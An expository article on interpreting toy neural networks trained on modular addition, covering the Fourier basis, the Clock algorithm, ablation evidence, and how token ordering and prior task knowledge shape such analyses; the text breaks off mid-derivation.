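# How far interpretations of toy neural networks depend on knowing the algorithm in advance

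## Grokked networks and the three things an analyst may know beforehand

Mechanistic interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by analysing its internal numbers. A neural network computes in a series of steps, multiplying its input by tables of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passing the intermediate results, called activations, through simple nonlinear functions. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the outputs closer to the right answers. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, and it is very hard to recover from a large network. Many researchers therefore study toy networks, which are small enough to inspect completely and perform a task that can be stated in one line. The most popular task is modular addition, which Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine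 Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call "essentially the fruit fly of grokking".

Researchers describe their explanations of some of these small networks as complete. But they had chosen the tasks themselves, and the mathematics they used in the explanations fits those tasks unusually well. Anyone who hopes to do the same for a network with an unknown algorithm needs to know how much these advantages helped.

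### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Each input can take only p values, so a table of p × p entries contains every answer. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses p = 113 for its main network, which gives 12,769 entries. The researcher trains the network on some of the entries and tests it on the rest. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares the network's task to solving a Sudoku, where the blanks follow from the entries already filled in.

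The network receives each number as a bare symbol, or token. A one-hot input represents each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. For p = 7, the number 4 becomes (0,0,0,0,1,0,0) and the number 5 becomes (0,0,0,0,0,1,0). Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so the input doesn't show that 4 is next to 5 or that 6 is larger than 2. Power and colleagues intended this, so that the network could learn about a symbol only from the equations in which it appears.

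Multiplying a weight matrix by a one-hot vector picks out one column of the matrix. The network's first matrix therefore works as a lookup table that holds a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied (a small network of the same kind as those behind today's chatbots), each embedding has 128 numbers.

A still simpler design shows the whole path from input to answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analyse a network with a single layer of hidden neurons. With one-hot inputs x and y, its output is

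$$f(x,y)=\sum_{m}\xi_m\,\sigma\big(\theta_m[x]+\theta_m[y]\big).$$

Neuron m has one input weight for each token, and these weights form the list θ_m. The network adds the entries for x and y, then applies the function σ to the sum. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network multiplies the result by a second list, ξ_m, which has one entry for each possible answer. Summing these products over all neurons gives p scores called logits, one per possible answer, and the network chooses the answer with the highest logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If p = 7 and the correct answer has a logit of 5 while the other six have 0, the correct answer gets a probability of about 0.96.

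Power and colleagues gave the name grokking to delayed generalisation. A network fits its training data early, but its answers to the held-back entries stay close to guesswork until it has trained much longer on the same data. Grokked networks are attractive to interpret because memorising the training entries would not explain correct answers for pairs the network has seen in neither order. (It may get 5 + 4 from 4 + 5, since swapping x and y in the formula above changes nothing.) Once a network answers the held-back entries correctly, its weights presumably contain some general procedure for an analyst to find.

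### The same weights in another basis

The input weights θ of one neuron in a seven-token network form a vector in a seven-dimensional space. Writing this vector down requires a basis, a set of directions along which to measure it. The obvious choice is the token basis, which has one direction per token, so the coordinates are the seven weights themselves. Other bases are equally legitimate. Changing the basis is like turning the grid on a map, which changes the towns' coordinates without moving the towns. It gives new numbers for the same weights, loses no information and leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

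The Fourier basis consists of waves over the tokens, taken in a given order. It has one constant direction and, for each frequency k from 1 to (p−1)/2, a cosine wave and a sine wave. For token j these have the values

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k j}{p}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{p}}\sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k j}{p}\Big).$$

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave makes as j runs once through all the tokens. For p = 7 there are three frequencies, so there are 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 directions, as many as there are tokens. The discrete Fourier transform computes the coordinates in this basis. It multiplies the list of weights, entry by entry, by one of the basis waves, adds up the products, and repeats this for every wave.

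Suppose now that the neuron's weights follow a single cosine wave of frequency 1, so that θ[j] = cos(2πj/7). In the token basis they look like this:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 | −0.223 | 0.623 |

None of the seven numbers is zero, and a reader who did not suspect a wave might well see nothing in them. The discrete Fourier transform gives this:

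| Direction | constant | cos, k=1 | sin, k=1 | cos, k=2 | sin, k=2 | cos, k=3 | sin, k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0 | 1.871 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one nonzero coefficient is 1.871, because the squares of the seven weights add up to 3.5, and 3.5 times √(2/7) is 1.871. The products in every other direction sum to zero. If the wave had started at some other point in its cycle, it would have needed both the cosine and the sine at k = 1, so He and colleagues combine the two into a magnitude and a phase, and count frequencies instead of single coefficients.

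A vector is sparse in a basis when only a few of its coefficients differ clearly from zero, though the cutoffs for "few" and "clearly" are a matter of convention. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all coefficients have the same size and approaches 1 when only one is non-zero. The list above has a Gini coefficient of about 0.25 in the token basis and 0.86 in the Fourier basis, so sparsity depends on the basis as well as the vector. The one-hot vector for token 3, by contrast, is sparser in the token basis, where it has a single non-zero entry. In the Fourier basis, all seven of its coefficients are non-zero, ranging in size from 0.12 to 0.52.

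Sparsity in a single neuron is weak evidence if the analyst chose the basis after looking at the weights. Any list of numbers, even a random one, has only one nonzero coefficient in a basis that includes that list as a direction, so the analyst can always find a basis that makes one neuron look simple. Sparsity is stronger evidence when a single basis, fixed in advance for independent reasons, makes hundreds of neurons sparse at once. The Fourier basis is a candidate for such a basis in modular addition, but it requires an ordering of the tokens, which the analyst must supply because one-hot inputs do not contain one.

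### Task, basis and algorithm

Nanda and colleagues explained a grokked modular-addition network in Fourier terms, saying that it places its inputs on circles and adds them by rotation. An explanation like this draws on three separate pieces of knowledge, any of which the analyst may have had before examining the network.

Task knowledge is knowing which function the network computes, such as (a + b) mod 113. Basis knowledge is knowing the basis in which the weights and activations become simple. Algorithm knowledge is knowing the steps by which the network computes the answer from the inputs. Each can be partial. Before the analysis, an analyst usually has only an uncertain candidate for the function, basis or algorithm, but a good candidate helps a great deal because the analyst then knows what to look for.

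Neuroscientists have long drawn a similar distinction. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend that interpretability researchers use the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis, which they illustrate with a cash register. The top level is what the machine does, which is add. The middle level covers how it represents numbers, which may be in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and the steps it follows, such as adding the lowest digits first and carrying if it uses decimals. The bottom level is the gears or silicon. Marr put the representation and the steps on a single level, but splitting them is useful for toy networks because an analyst can know one without knowing the other. For example, an analyst who learns that a machine stores its numbers in binary still doesn't know whether it adds bit by bit or looks the sum up in a stored table.

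Knowing the task leaves the algorithm open. A network that had memorised all 12,769 entries of the addition table for p = 113 would give the same answer to every sum as a network that rotates points around a circle. Someone who knew only that both add modulo 113 would have to examine their internals to tell them apart.

Knowing the task does not tell the analyst which basis to use either. Power and colleagues point out that multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo a prime p has the same table as addition modulo p − 1, once the symbols are renamed. A network that sees only arbitrary symbols therefore cannot distinguish the two. The analyst knows the names and may be misled by them. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) argues that this happened to earlier researchers, who knew that their networks multiplied but looked in a basis made for addition. *Probability-Signature Dynamics*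 (2026) raises a similar problem with theory, objecting that an earlier mathematical account of how these networks learn had to presuppose a link between the Fourier basis and modular addition. The paper adds that training need not find Fourier waves just because they can represent modular addition.

Knowing the right basis also leaves the algorithm's steps open, though this is less obvious because so much of the network looks simple after the change of basis. At least two algorithms for modular addition use the same Fourier basis. As Nguyen recounts, Zhong and colleagues named them the Clock and the Pizza in 2023. Both place the numbers on circles, but they combine the two points differently. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shows how hard they are to tell apart. It takes two artificial tables of logits, one following the Clock and one the Pizza, and fits each with the trigonometric functions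 that belong to the other algorithm. The wrong functions explain 81 per cent of the variance in both cases, so a good Fourier fit is compatible with either algorithm. The two can be separated by adding the Pizza's functions to the Clock's, which raises the explained variance by 0.19 on the Pizza table. The paper reports almost no gain for trained networks. This test works well, but only for an analyst who already has both algorithms written down, and it cannot reveal a third that nobody has thought of.

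The basis does not determine the task either, since waves over the numbers in circular order suit both addition and subtraction modulo p. Knowing the algorithm tells an analyst the most of the three, because anyone who knows every step can carry them out and so recover the function. Analysts are also least likely to have this knowledge in advance, unless the task is so familiar that its good algorithms are already in textbooks.

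### What an ordinary network would leave out

In the well-known analyses of modular addition, the researchers knew the task completely because they had generated the table themselves. The other two kinds of prior knowledge need a closer look at how the work was done. Did the researchers start with the Fourier basis, or did they arrive at it from something they saw in the weights? Did they expect the trigonometric steps before looking for them, and did their final checks depend on the same expectation?

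An analyst knows less beforehand about a network trained on ordinary data, such as text or photographs. The analyst knows that a language model is trained to predict the next token, but this is weaker than task knowledge, because no formula gives the correct continuation of a sentence the way (a + b) mod p gives the correct sum. It is even less clear what a group of neurons in the middle of the network should contribute to the prediction, and no one has a specification for it. Without a known function, there is no group structure to suggest a basis, and without a basis it is hard even to say which patterns an algorithm would have to explain. Several of the toy-network researchers acknowledge this difference. Nanda and colleagues write that the training measures they derived from their explanation are specific to small networks on one algorithmic task. Pearce and colleagues write that it is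 not yet clear how to apply such techniques to the largest models. He, Wang and colleagues note that theories of how networks learn features mostly assume well-structured target functions, which leaves learning from natural data largely unexplained.

Which of the three kinds of knowledge did the successful analyses use, and at which step? Could an analyst without that kind of knowledge have reached the same explanation another way?

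## How the modular-addition network was read, step by step

In 2022, Neel Nanda published a first account of how a small transformer adds modulo 113, and Nanda and colleagues published the full analysis in 2023. Their paper presents the algorithm before the evidence for it, but the researchers made their discoveries in a different order. That order matters here because the researchers did not have to know in advance anything they read off the network.

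### The network and its training

The transformer has a single layer and reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. It first embeds each token. Four attention heads then carry information from a and b to the equals sign, and each head computes how to divide its attention between the two. The result passes through a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 ReLU neurons, and two final matrices turn the neurons' activations into 113 logits.

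The researchers trained this network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a weight stays large only if updates from the training data keep enlarging it. The network soon fitted its training pairs but needed around 10,000 epochs to answer the others correctly. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar restraint.

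The researchers measured performance by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability results in a loss of 4.73. The finished network had a loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on the pairs it had not trained on.

Besides the formula, the researchers knew which token stood for which number, and they could run the network on every possible input. They had also chosen an architecture that is easy to analyse. Co-author Tom Lieberum had built a minimal version without layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers that complicates the algebra.

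Two measurements simplified the network further. The equals sign gives only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of its attention to itself, so the researchers ignored that part. They also ignored the skip connection, a path that carries information around the MLP. Cutting it left the accuracy unchanged and raised the loss to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is nearly four times as high but still tiny. What remains is a simple relation,

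$$\text{Logits}(a,b)\approx W_L\,\text{MLP}(a,b),$$

where MLP(a,b) is the list of 512 neuron activations and W_L, the neuron-to-logit map, is the product of the two final matrices. Reaching this point took knowledge of the architecture and some measuring, but no idea of how the network adds.

### From a repeating pattern to five frequencies

Lieberum also observed that a neuron's activations, plotted as colours on a grid with a along one side and b along the other, form a pattern that repeats in both directions. The rest of the analysis depends on this observation. The first neuron's pattern repeats with frequency 42, and the weight that the first attention head gives to a repeats with frequency 35.

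Anyone can see such a pattern without a theory of addition, but a grid has to list the tokens in some order. The published grids list them from 0 to 112, an order taken from the researchers' knowledge of what the tokens meant.

In his talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls that these patterns were known before he started work on the network. (Earlier papers had also plotted the embeddings along the two directions in which they vary most and found a circle.) The patterns looked periodic, so he applied a Fourier transform, the standard tool for periodic data, to see what would happen. The researchers therefore got the Fourier basis from the network, with the help of an ordering from the task, rather than from a theory that called for it.

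They applied the transform to each of the 128 rows of the embedding matrix, each with one value per token, and combined the 128 coefficients for each wave into a single size. With p = 113 there are 56 possible frequencies. Only six had a size clearly above zero, and only five of those appeared to matter in the later layers: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the network's key frequencies. Nanda could not say why the embedding contained a sixth.

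As noted in the talk, the untrained network is a natural control, because its embedding matrix is random and does not look sparse in the Fourier basis. Nanda and Lieberum also could not have tailored the basis to these weights, because the Fourier basis has no adjustable parts once the order of the tokens is fixed. The same basis also simplified the attention heads, most of the neurons and the output.

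An analyst could not know the key frequencies in advance. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. One used the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another used 40, 44 and 53, and the other two each used a different set of four. *Grokking on modular addition*, a published set of training runs that includes a rerun of the p = 113 design, also describes circular embeddings, with token k near the point (cos(2πfk/p), sin(2πfk/p)) for some frequency f.

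### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Nanda and colleagues call the procedure they found Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the Clock. For a key frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/p, the angle by which a point on the circle turns when the number goes up by one. The steps are as follows.

1. The embedding looks up cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a) for the token a, and does the same for b.

2. The attention heads and the neurons multiply these values to obtain waves in the sum:

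$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

3. For each possible answer c, the map W_L computes

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))=\cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_kc)+\sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_kc).$$

For each answer c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers, so they can be stored in the weights, and this step needs only a matrix multiplication.

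4. The network adds these cosines over all the key frequencies to get the logit for c.

If a + b is at least p, its angle exceeds the remainder's angle by w_k p = 2πk, which is k full turns, so the two angles have the same cosine. The network therefore doesn't need a separate step to take the remainder.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest logit even with one frequency, but the margin is very small. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. If all five key frequencies count equally, it totals about 1.4, while the correct answer totals 5.

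The researchers found the waves in the weights, but their formula for combining them depended a good deal on knowing the task. An analyst who finds sines and cosines of a and b at the input, and knows that the output depends on a + b, will soon think of the trigonometric addition formulas. Without knowing the function, the analyst would have to consider many other ways of combining the same waves. The researchers then used measurements to test this specific formula.

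### Testing the output side

They began with W_L. Each of its 512 columns lists how strongly one neuron pushes each of the 113 answers up or down. A Fourier transform along the answers gave an approximation with ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency:

$$W_L\approx\sum_{k\in\{14,35,41,42,52\}}\cos(w_k)\,u_k^{T}+\sin(w_k)\,v_k^{T}.$$

In this formula, cos(w_k) is the list of values cos(w_k c) over all answers c. The lists u_k and v_k have one entry per neuron and come directly from the weights. The part of W_L that the formula misses has a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below 0.55 per cent of the norm of W_L. For a matrix of random numbers, ten directions out of 113 would miss about 95 per cent. This is strong evidence that the output side uses five waves. The test requires an ordering of the answers and the Fourier basis, but its result would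 be the same if the network used the same waves to compute some other function of a and b.

The next measurement depends on knowing the algorithm. The researchers multiplied the neuron activations by each u_k and v_k, which gives one number for every pair (a,b). If the network follows the algorithm, the number for u_k should be a multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)). By the addition formula, this wave is the product of the cosines for a and b minus the product of their sines, so the two products should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. The measured coefficients were 44.6 and −43.6 for frequency 14, and 60.5 and −65.5 for frequency 52, where the match was looser. Over the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance.

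The candidate algorithm could have failed this test, because a network that combined its inputs by subtraction would have shown two coefficients with the same sign. The researchers had also taken the ten directions from the output weights alone, without looking at the activations they then tested.

The third measurement compares the algorithm with the logits. The researchers fitted the sum of α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)) to all 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.44 million numbers, adjusting only the five coefficients α_k. The fit explained 95 per cent of the variance.

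Some of this success is due to the task itself. A perfect lookup table, which gives one high logit to the correct answer and the same low logit to all others, is also a sum of cosines of a + b − c, with all 56 frequencies in equal amounts. The form of the fitted function is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism. It is more surprising that five frequencies are enough, since any five would explain only about 9 per cent of the variance in the lookup table. Even so, the fit does not distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm.

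### Neurons and attention heads

To see where the multiplication happens, Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation with waves of one key frequency in a and b and products of two such waves. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6 per cent, this explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, and their output weights keep the groups separate. For example, the output weights of the 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 contain almost nothing except the sine and cosine of that frequency.

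The 85 per cent threshold is a convention, and 79 neurons fall below it. Nanda's first account mentions a cluster of neurons that belongs to no particular frequency. Their inputs are positive for every pair of numbers being added, so ReLU leaves those inputs unchanged, and Nanda was not sure what the neurons were for.

The attention heads are more regular. In all four, the share of attention that a head gives to a follows the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b, which explains 97.9 to 99.1 per cent of the variance. Heads can also be used to multiply, because each one multiplies its attention weights by the information it copies. Two heads do this at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have nearly opposite attention patterns and copy nearly the same information, so together they mainly make the embeddings larger. The researchers speculate that weight decay keeps the embeddings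 small and that these heads make up for it.

The neurons must therefore compute the products at the remaining frequencies. The explanation of this step is less complete than that of the others. ReLU only sets negative numbers to zero, and it isn't obvious how this produces a product of two waves. The fitted functions describe the neurons' outputs but don't derive them from the inputs. Nanda had thought attention was the natural place for multiplication, and ReLU's role surprised him. This step would have been hard to predict from the ideal algorithm, and it is also where the Pizza algorithm differs.

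### Removing and replacing parts

A component can fit a wave closely even if the network doesn't depend on the resemblance. To test for dependence, the researchers ran ablations, in which they replaced or removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Loss afterwards (originally 2.4 × 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted functions | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
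| Keep only waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of W_L | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions of W_L | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else makes it do better than before. The researchers also removed frequencies from the logits one at a time, and performance suffered only when the frequency was one of the five key ones. In the four networks trained from different starting weights, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

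Together, these results make it very hard to believe that the five frequencies are a by-product of some other mechanism. However, part of the improvement in loss in the second row of the table comes from task knowledge, which the researchers built into the ablation when they chose which waves to keep. A wave in a + b has the same value for all 113 pairs with the same sum, so keeping only such waves averages the logits over those pairs, which all have the same correct answer. Because the loss is convex in the logits, this averaging can never raise the mean loss over the pairs. A network with a quite different mechanism would benefit from it too. It is more telling that the network still works without the other 51 frequencies.

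The results are less clear for some of the other networks. Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis while varying the modulus, the number of layers, the share of training data and the method of regularisation (weight decay is one such method). They conclude that every network that had weight decay and generalised uses some variation of the algorithm. One of these networks, trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, answers more than 99.95 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, but waves at its two listed key frequencies explain only 63.9 per cent of the variance in its logits.

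Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, fit the interpretation even less well on some measures. With a fifth of the neurons off at a time, they had eight or nine key frequencies, and their embeddings had a Gini coefficient of about 0.2 in the Fourier basis, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks with weight decay in the same comparison. They were still right about 99.6 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that these networks needed longer training and that dropout forces them to keep spare copies of their computation. It's doubtful that anyone would have recognised the algorithm in these networks without the clean main network as a model.

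### Following the algorithm through training

The researchers wanted to explain grokking, so they turned two of their ablations into measures they could compute at any point in training. Both measures start by splitting the logits for all 12,769 pairs into waves over a and b.

Restricted loss is the network's loss when the researchers keep only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It estimates how well the network would do if it used the general algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researchers remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. This removal should sharply increase the loss if the network gets its training answers from the general algorithm, but it should hardly affect memorised answers, because those should be spread over many waves.

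The two measures divide the main network's training into three phases. The table also lists the Gini coefficient of the weight matrices in the Fourier basis and the sum of all squared weights.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off | basis and key frequencies |
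| Restricted loss | stays high | starts to fall | keeps falling | basis and key frequencies |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply | basis |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls | falls sharply | neither |
| Test loss | stays high | stays high | drops suddenly | neither |

Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training loss stays low and the test loss stays high, but excluded loss rises. This means that the network's answers on the training pairs depend increasingly on the key frequencies. The general algorithm is largely in place before the test loss falls, which happens suddenly when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were interfering with the algorithm. The researchers could not have discovered this from the training and test loss curves.

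The researchers found the key frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to W_L in the finished network and taking the frequencies with clearly non-zero coefficients. They then went back to the saved earlier versions. They could not have done the same analysis during training, because there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and at epoch 2,000 nobody would have known which choice to track.

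Excluded loss can also be calculated without knowing the key frequencies of the finished network. A footnote in the paper describes removing each of the 56 frequencies in turn and taking the highest resulting loss, which the researchers report gives broadly similar curves. This method still assumes the Fourier basis and the order of the tokens. The researchers also say that they have no general criterion for predicting when the sudden improvement will come.

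### What Nanda knew beforehand

Nanda writes that he did not predict or understand the algorithm beforehand, did nothing to steer the network towards it, and thought of it only while working through the weights. The paper's contribution statement fits this account, since it credits Lieberum with finding the periodicity and Nanda with discovering the algorithm from the main network.

He also mentions that a friend had independently found the same algorithm while exploring grokking. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, knew of someone who had found it by asking how one would solve the problem as a transformer. These are anecdotes, possibly about the same person, and neither comes with a date or a written derivation. They suggest that a capable person who knew the task and the architecture could reach the algorithm without looking at any weights, though they don't contradict Nanda. This is not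 surprising, since teachers often introduce modular arithmetic with a clock face.

The main analysis therefore used complete knowledge of the task throughout. Its basis came from a pattern in the network that was visible because of the order of the tokens, and Nanda worked out the algorithm from that basis and the task. He did not need to know the algorithm in advance, but the problem had a short algorithm that a mathematically trained reader could find.

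### Why the Fourier basis suits modular addition

About nine months after the first account, the mathematician Spencer Becker-Kahn argued that the Fourier basis should not have seemed mysterious at all. His argument starts with the one-hot inputs. One can treat the input for x as a function $\mathbf 1_x(t)$ that equals 1 at t = x and 0 elsewhere. The network has to turn $\mathbf 1_x$ and $\mathbf 1_y$ into $\mathbf 1_{x+y}$, with all positions taken modulo p. This operation is a convolution:

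$$(\mathbf 1_x*\mathbf 1_y)(t)=\sum_{s}\mathbf 1_x(t-s)\,\mathbf 1_y(s)=\mathbf 1_{x+y}(t).$$

The second factor is zero unless s = y, and the first is then zero unless t − y = x, so the only nonzero term has t = x + y. With p = 7, x = 5 and y = 4, that term puts the 1 at t = 9, which is position 2 modulo 7.

It is convenient to write the Fourier transform with complex numbers, which hold a cosine and a sine together: $\hat f(k)=\sum_t f(t)\,e^{-2\pi ikt/p}$. Substituting u = t − s in the transform of a convolution gives

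$$\widehat{f*g}(k)=\sum_{t}\sum_{s}f(t-s)\,g(s)\,e^{-2\pi ikt/p}=\Big(\sum_u f(u)\,e^{-2\pi iku/p}\Big)\Big(\sum_s g(s)\,e^{-2\pi iks/p}\Big)=\hat f(k)\,\hat g(k).$$

In the token basis, every entry of the result mixes many entries of f and g. In the Fourier basis, each frequency needs a single multiplication and has nothing to do with the others. Mathematicians express this by saying that the Fourier basis diagonalises convolution, and it is essentially the only basis that does so for all convolutions at once. For the one-hot inputs, the multiplication is

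$$e^{-2\pi ikx/p}\cdot e^{-2\pi iky/p}=e^{-2\pi ik(x+y)/p},$$

which adds two angles, exactly as in the second step of the algorithm. Transforming back gives

$$\mathbf 1_{x+y}(t)=\frac1p\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos\big(w_k(x+y-t)\big)\Big].$$

Apart from the constant, this is the sum of cosines that Nanda and colleagues found in the logits, except that it includes all 56 frequencies with equal weight.

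The derivation uses only knowledge of the task, and it yields both the basis and the outline of the algorithm. An analyst who had thought of it would have known to apply a Fourier transform before seeing any repeating pattern. It does not show that the network uses only five frequencies, or how the computation is divided between attention and ReLU. It also depends on the experimenters' choice of one-hot encoding. Becker-Kahn stresses that this encoding already transforms the problem, because it turns a number into a position in a list. Another mathematically minded reader replied that the encoding is as neutral as possible, since it imposes no relations among the tokens. Both points seem right, and together they mean that the convolution arises from the task and the encoding, before the network has learned anything.

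Shah did not accept that the argument removes most of the mystery. Ordinary addition, without a remainder, is also a convolution on one-hot inputs. If being a convolution were enough, a network trained on ordinary addition should also learn the Fourier basis, and Shah guessed that it would not. He expected it to learn an embedding that represents each number by its size, so that the network could add the two without multiplying waves. He pointed to an experiment on ordinary addition that had found such embeddings, but said that its architecture forced the two embeddings to be summed, which made the result nearly inevitable.

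Becker-Kahn answered that ordinary addition is the same as addition modulo some number too large to reach. Shah agreed, but this doesn't help the original argument. If the same convolution theorem covers both cases and the networks learn different representations, then something other than the theorem must determine which representation a network learns. The wraparound is a likely candidate. A network that adds numbers as sizes along a line needs an extra step whenever the sum passes p, but one that adds them as positions on a circle doesn't. Shah had little evidence and presented his view as a guess. The logical point doesn't depend on that evidence, because a basis that makes a task easy is not necessarily the only one that does, or the one that training finds.

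In the same discussion, Garrett Baker objected that the argument came after the algorithm was already known. He said it was like a professor leaving a lecture for ten minutes and returning to announce that a step in his proof is indeed trivial. Baker would have been far more impressed if someone had used such reasoning to predict a network's algorithm before anyone had found it. Becker-Kahn replied that theorists usually start by explaining existing observations and make predictions later. Baker accepted this defence and said he now thought the work more useful than he had at first.

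Baker's demand for a prediction is still a good one, because hindsight makes it easy to pick the right theorem. Before the Fourier pattern was known, a mathematician might have noticed that modular addition is a convolution, or noticed something else that did not help. The Kempner Institute's *Where Do Features Come From?* examines whether researchers can predict which mechanisms a network will learn. It also studies modular addition, in a simplified network without attention. That is a sensible place to develop a theory, but the researchers already know what the theory has to predict. The prediction Baker asked for would have to be about a network that nobody has yet explained.

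## Why the Fourier pattern disappears when the tokens are in the wrong order

Nanda and colleagues found their five key frequencies with the tokens listed in order from 0 to 112. If someone had secretly renamed all the tokens before training and given the researchers only the finished network, the network would add just as well, but the same Fourier transform would almost certainly show no clear peaks.

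### Renaming the tokens

Take the network with one layer of hidden neurons, with its input weights θ_m and output weights ξ_m. Let π be the secret renaming, so that token j appears as π(j) throughout the addition table. Now train a second network on the renamed table, starting from the first network's weights under the new names:

$$\theta'_m[\pi(j)]=\theta_m[j],\qquad \xi'_m[\pi(c)]=\xi_m[c].$$

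For every renamed input, the second network's output is the first network's output, renamed. The two therefore have the same loss, and each training step changes matching weights by the same amount, so the weights still match after every step. Weight decay preserves the match because it shrinks weights in the same way for every token. The random start makes no difference because the starting weights are drawn independently from a single distribution, so the renamed start is exactly as likely as the original.

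Gradient-based training is equivariant to permutations of the input, so renaming the tokens before training gives the same result as renaming them afterwards. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) states this formally for networks trained on modular addition with a regression loss.

The Fourier transform depends on the order of the tokens. Swapping the names of tokens 1 and 2 in the seven-token wave cos(2πj/7) lowers the size at frequency 1 from 1.87 to 1.49 and raises the sizes at frequencies 2 and 3 from zero to 0.71 and 0.88. Randomly renaming all the tokens spreads the wave evenly across the frequencies on average, so with p = 113 tokens, each of the 56 frequencies gets about 1.8 per cent of the sum of squares.

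Some renamings preserve the Fourier pattern. If π multiplies every number by the same non-zero u and then adds a constant, a wave of frequency k becomes a wave of frequency k/u (dividing modulo p), so its peak moves but doesn't spread out. For p = 113, this is true of 113 × 112 = 12,656 renamings out of about 10¹⁸⁴ possible ones. An analyst therefore doesn't need the exact order of the tokens, but a random guess has practically no chance of being good enough.

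### A wave over the logarithms modulo 7

With multiplication, the ordinary order of the tokens is already unsuitable, even if nobody renames them. Multiplying repeatedly by 3 modulo 7, starting from 1, gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. All six non-zero numbers appear, so 3 is called a generator. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of 3 that produces it, so the logarithms are 1→0, 3→1, 2→2, 6→3, 4→4 and 5→5.

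Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo 6. For example, 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 6, and the logarithms give 4 + 5 = 9, which leaves 3, the logarithm of 6. A network could therefore multiply by running the Clock algorithm on the logarithms. Suppose its embedding contains the corresponding wave,

$$\chi(a)=e^{2\pi i\log(a)/6}\ \text{ for } a=1,\dots,6,\qquad \chi(0)=0.$$

In logarithmic order this is a single frequency. An analyst who lists the tokens from 0 to 6 computes

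$$\hat\chi(k)=\sum_{a=1}^{6}\chi(a)\,e^{-2\pi i ka/7}.$$

Each of the six terms is a point on the unit circle. For k = 1 they are as follows.

| Token a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Angle of χ(a) | 0° | 120° | 60° | 240° | 300° | 180° |
| Angle of the term | −51.4° | 17.1° | −94.3° | 34.3° | 42.9° | −128.6° |
| Cosine | 0.623 | 0.956 | −0.075 | 0.826 | 0.733 | −0.623 |
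| Sine | −0.782 | 0.295 | −0.997 | 0.563 | 0.680 | −0.782 |

The cosines add up to 2.440 and the sines to −1.023, so the sum has magnitude 2.646, which is √7.

The other frequencies need no new calculation. Put b = ka modulo 7. As a runs through the six non-zero numbers, so does b, and log(a) = log(b) − log(k) modulo 6. Hence

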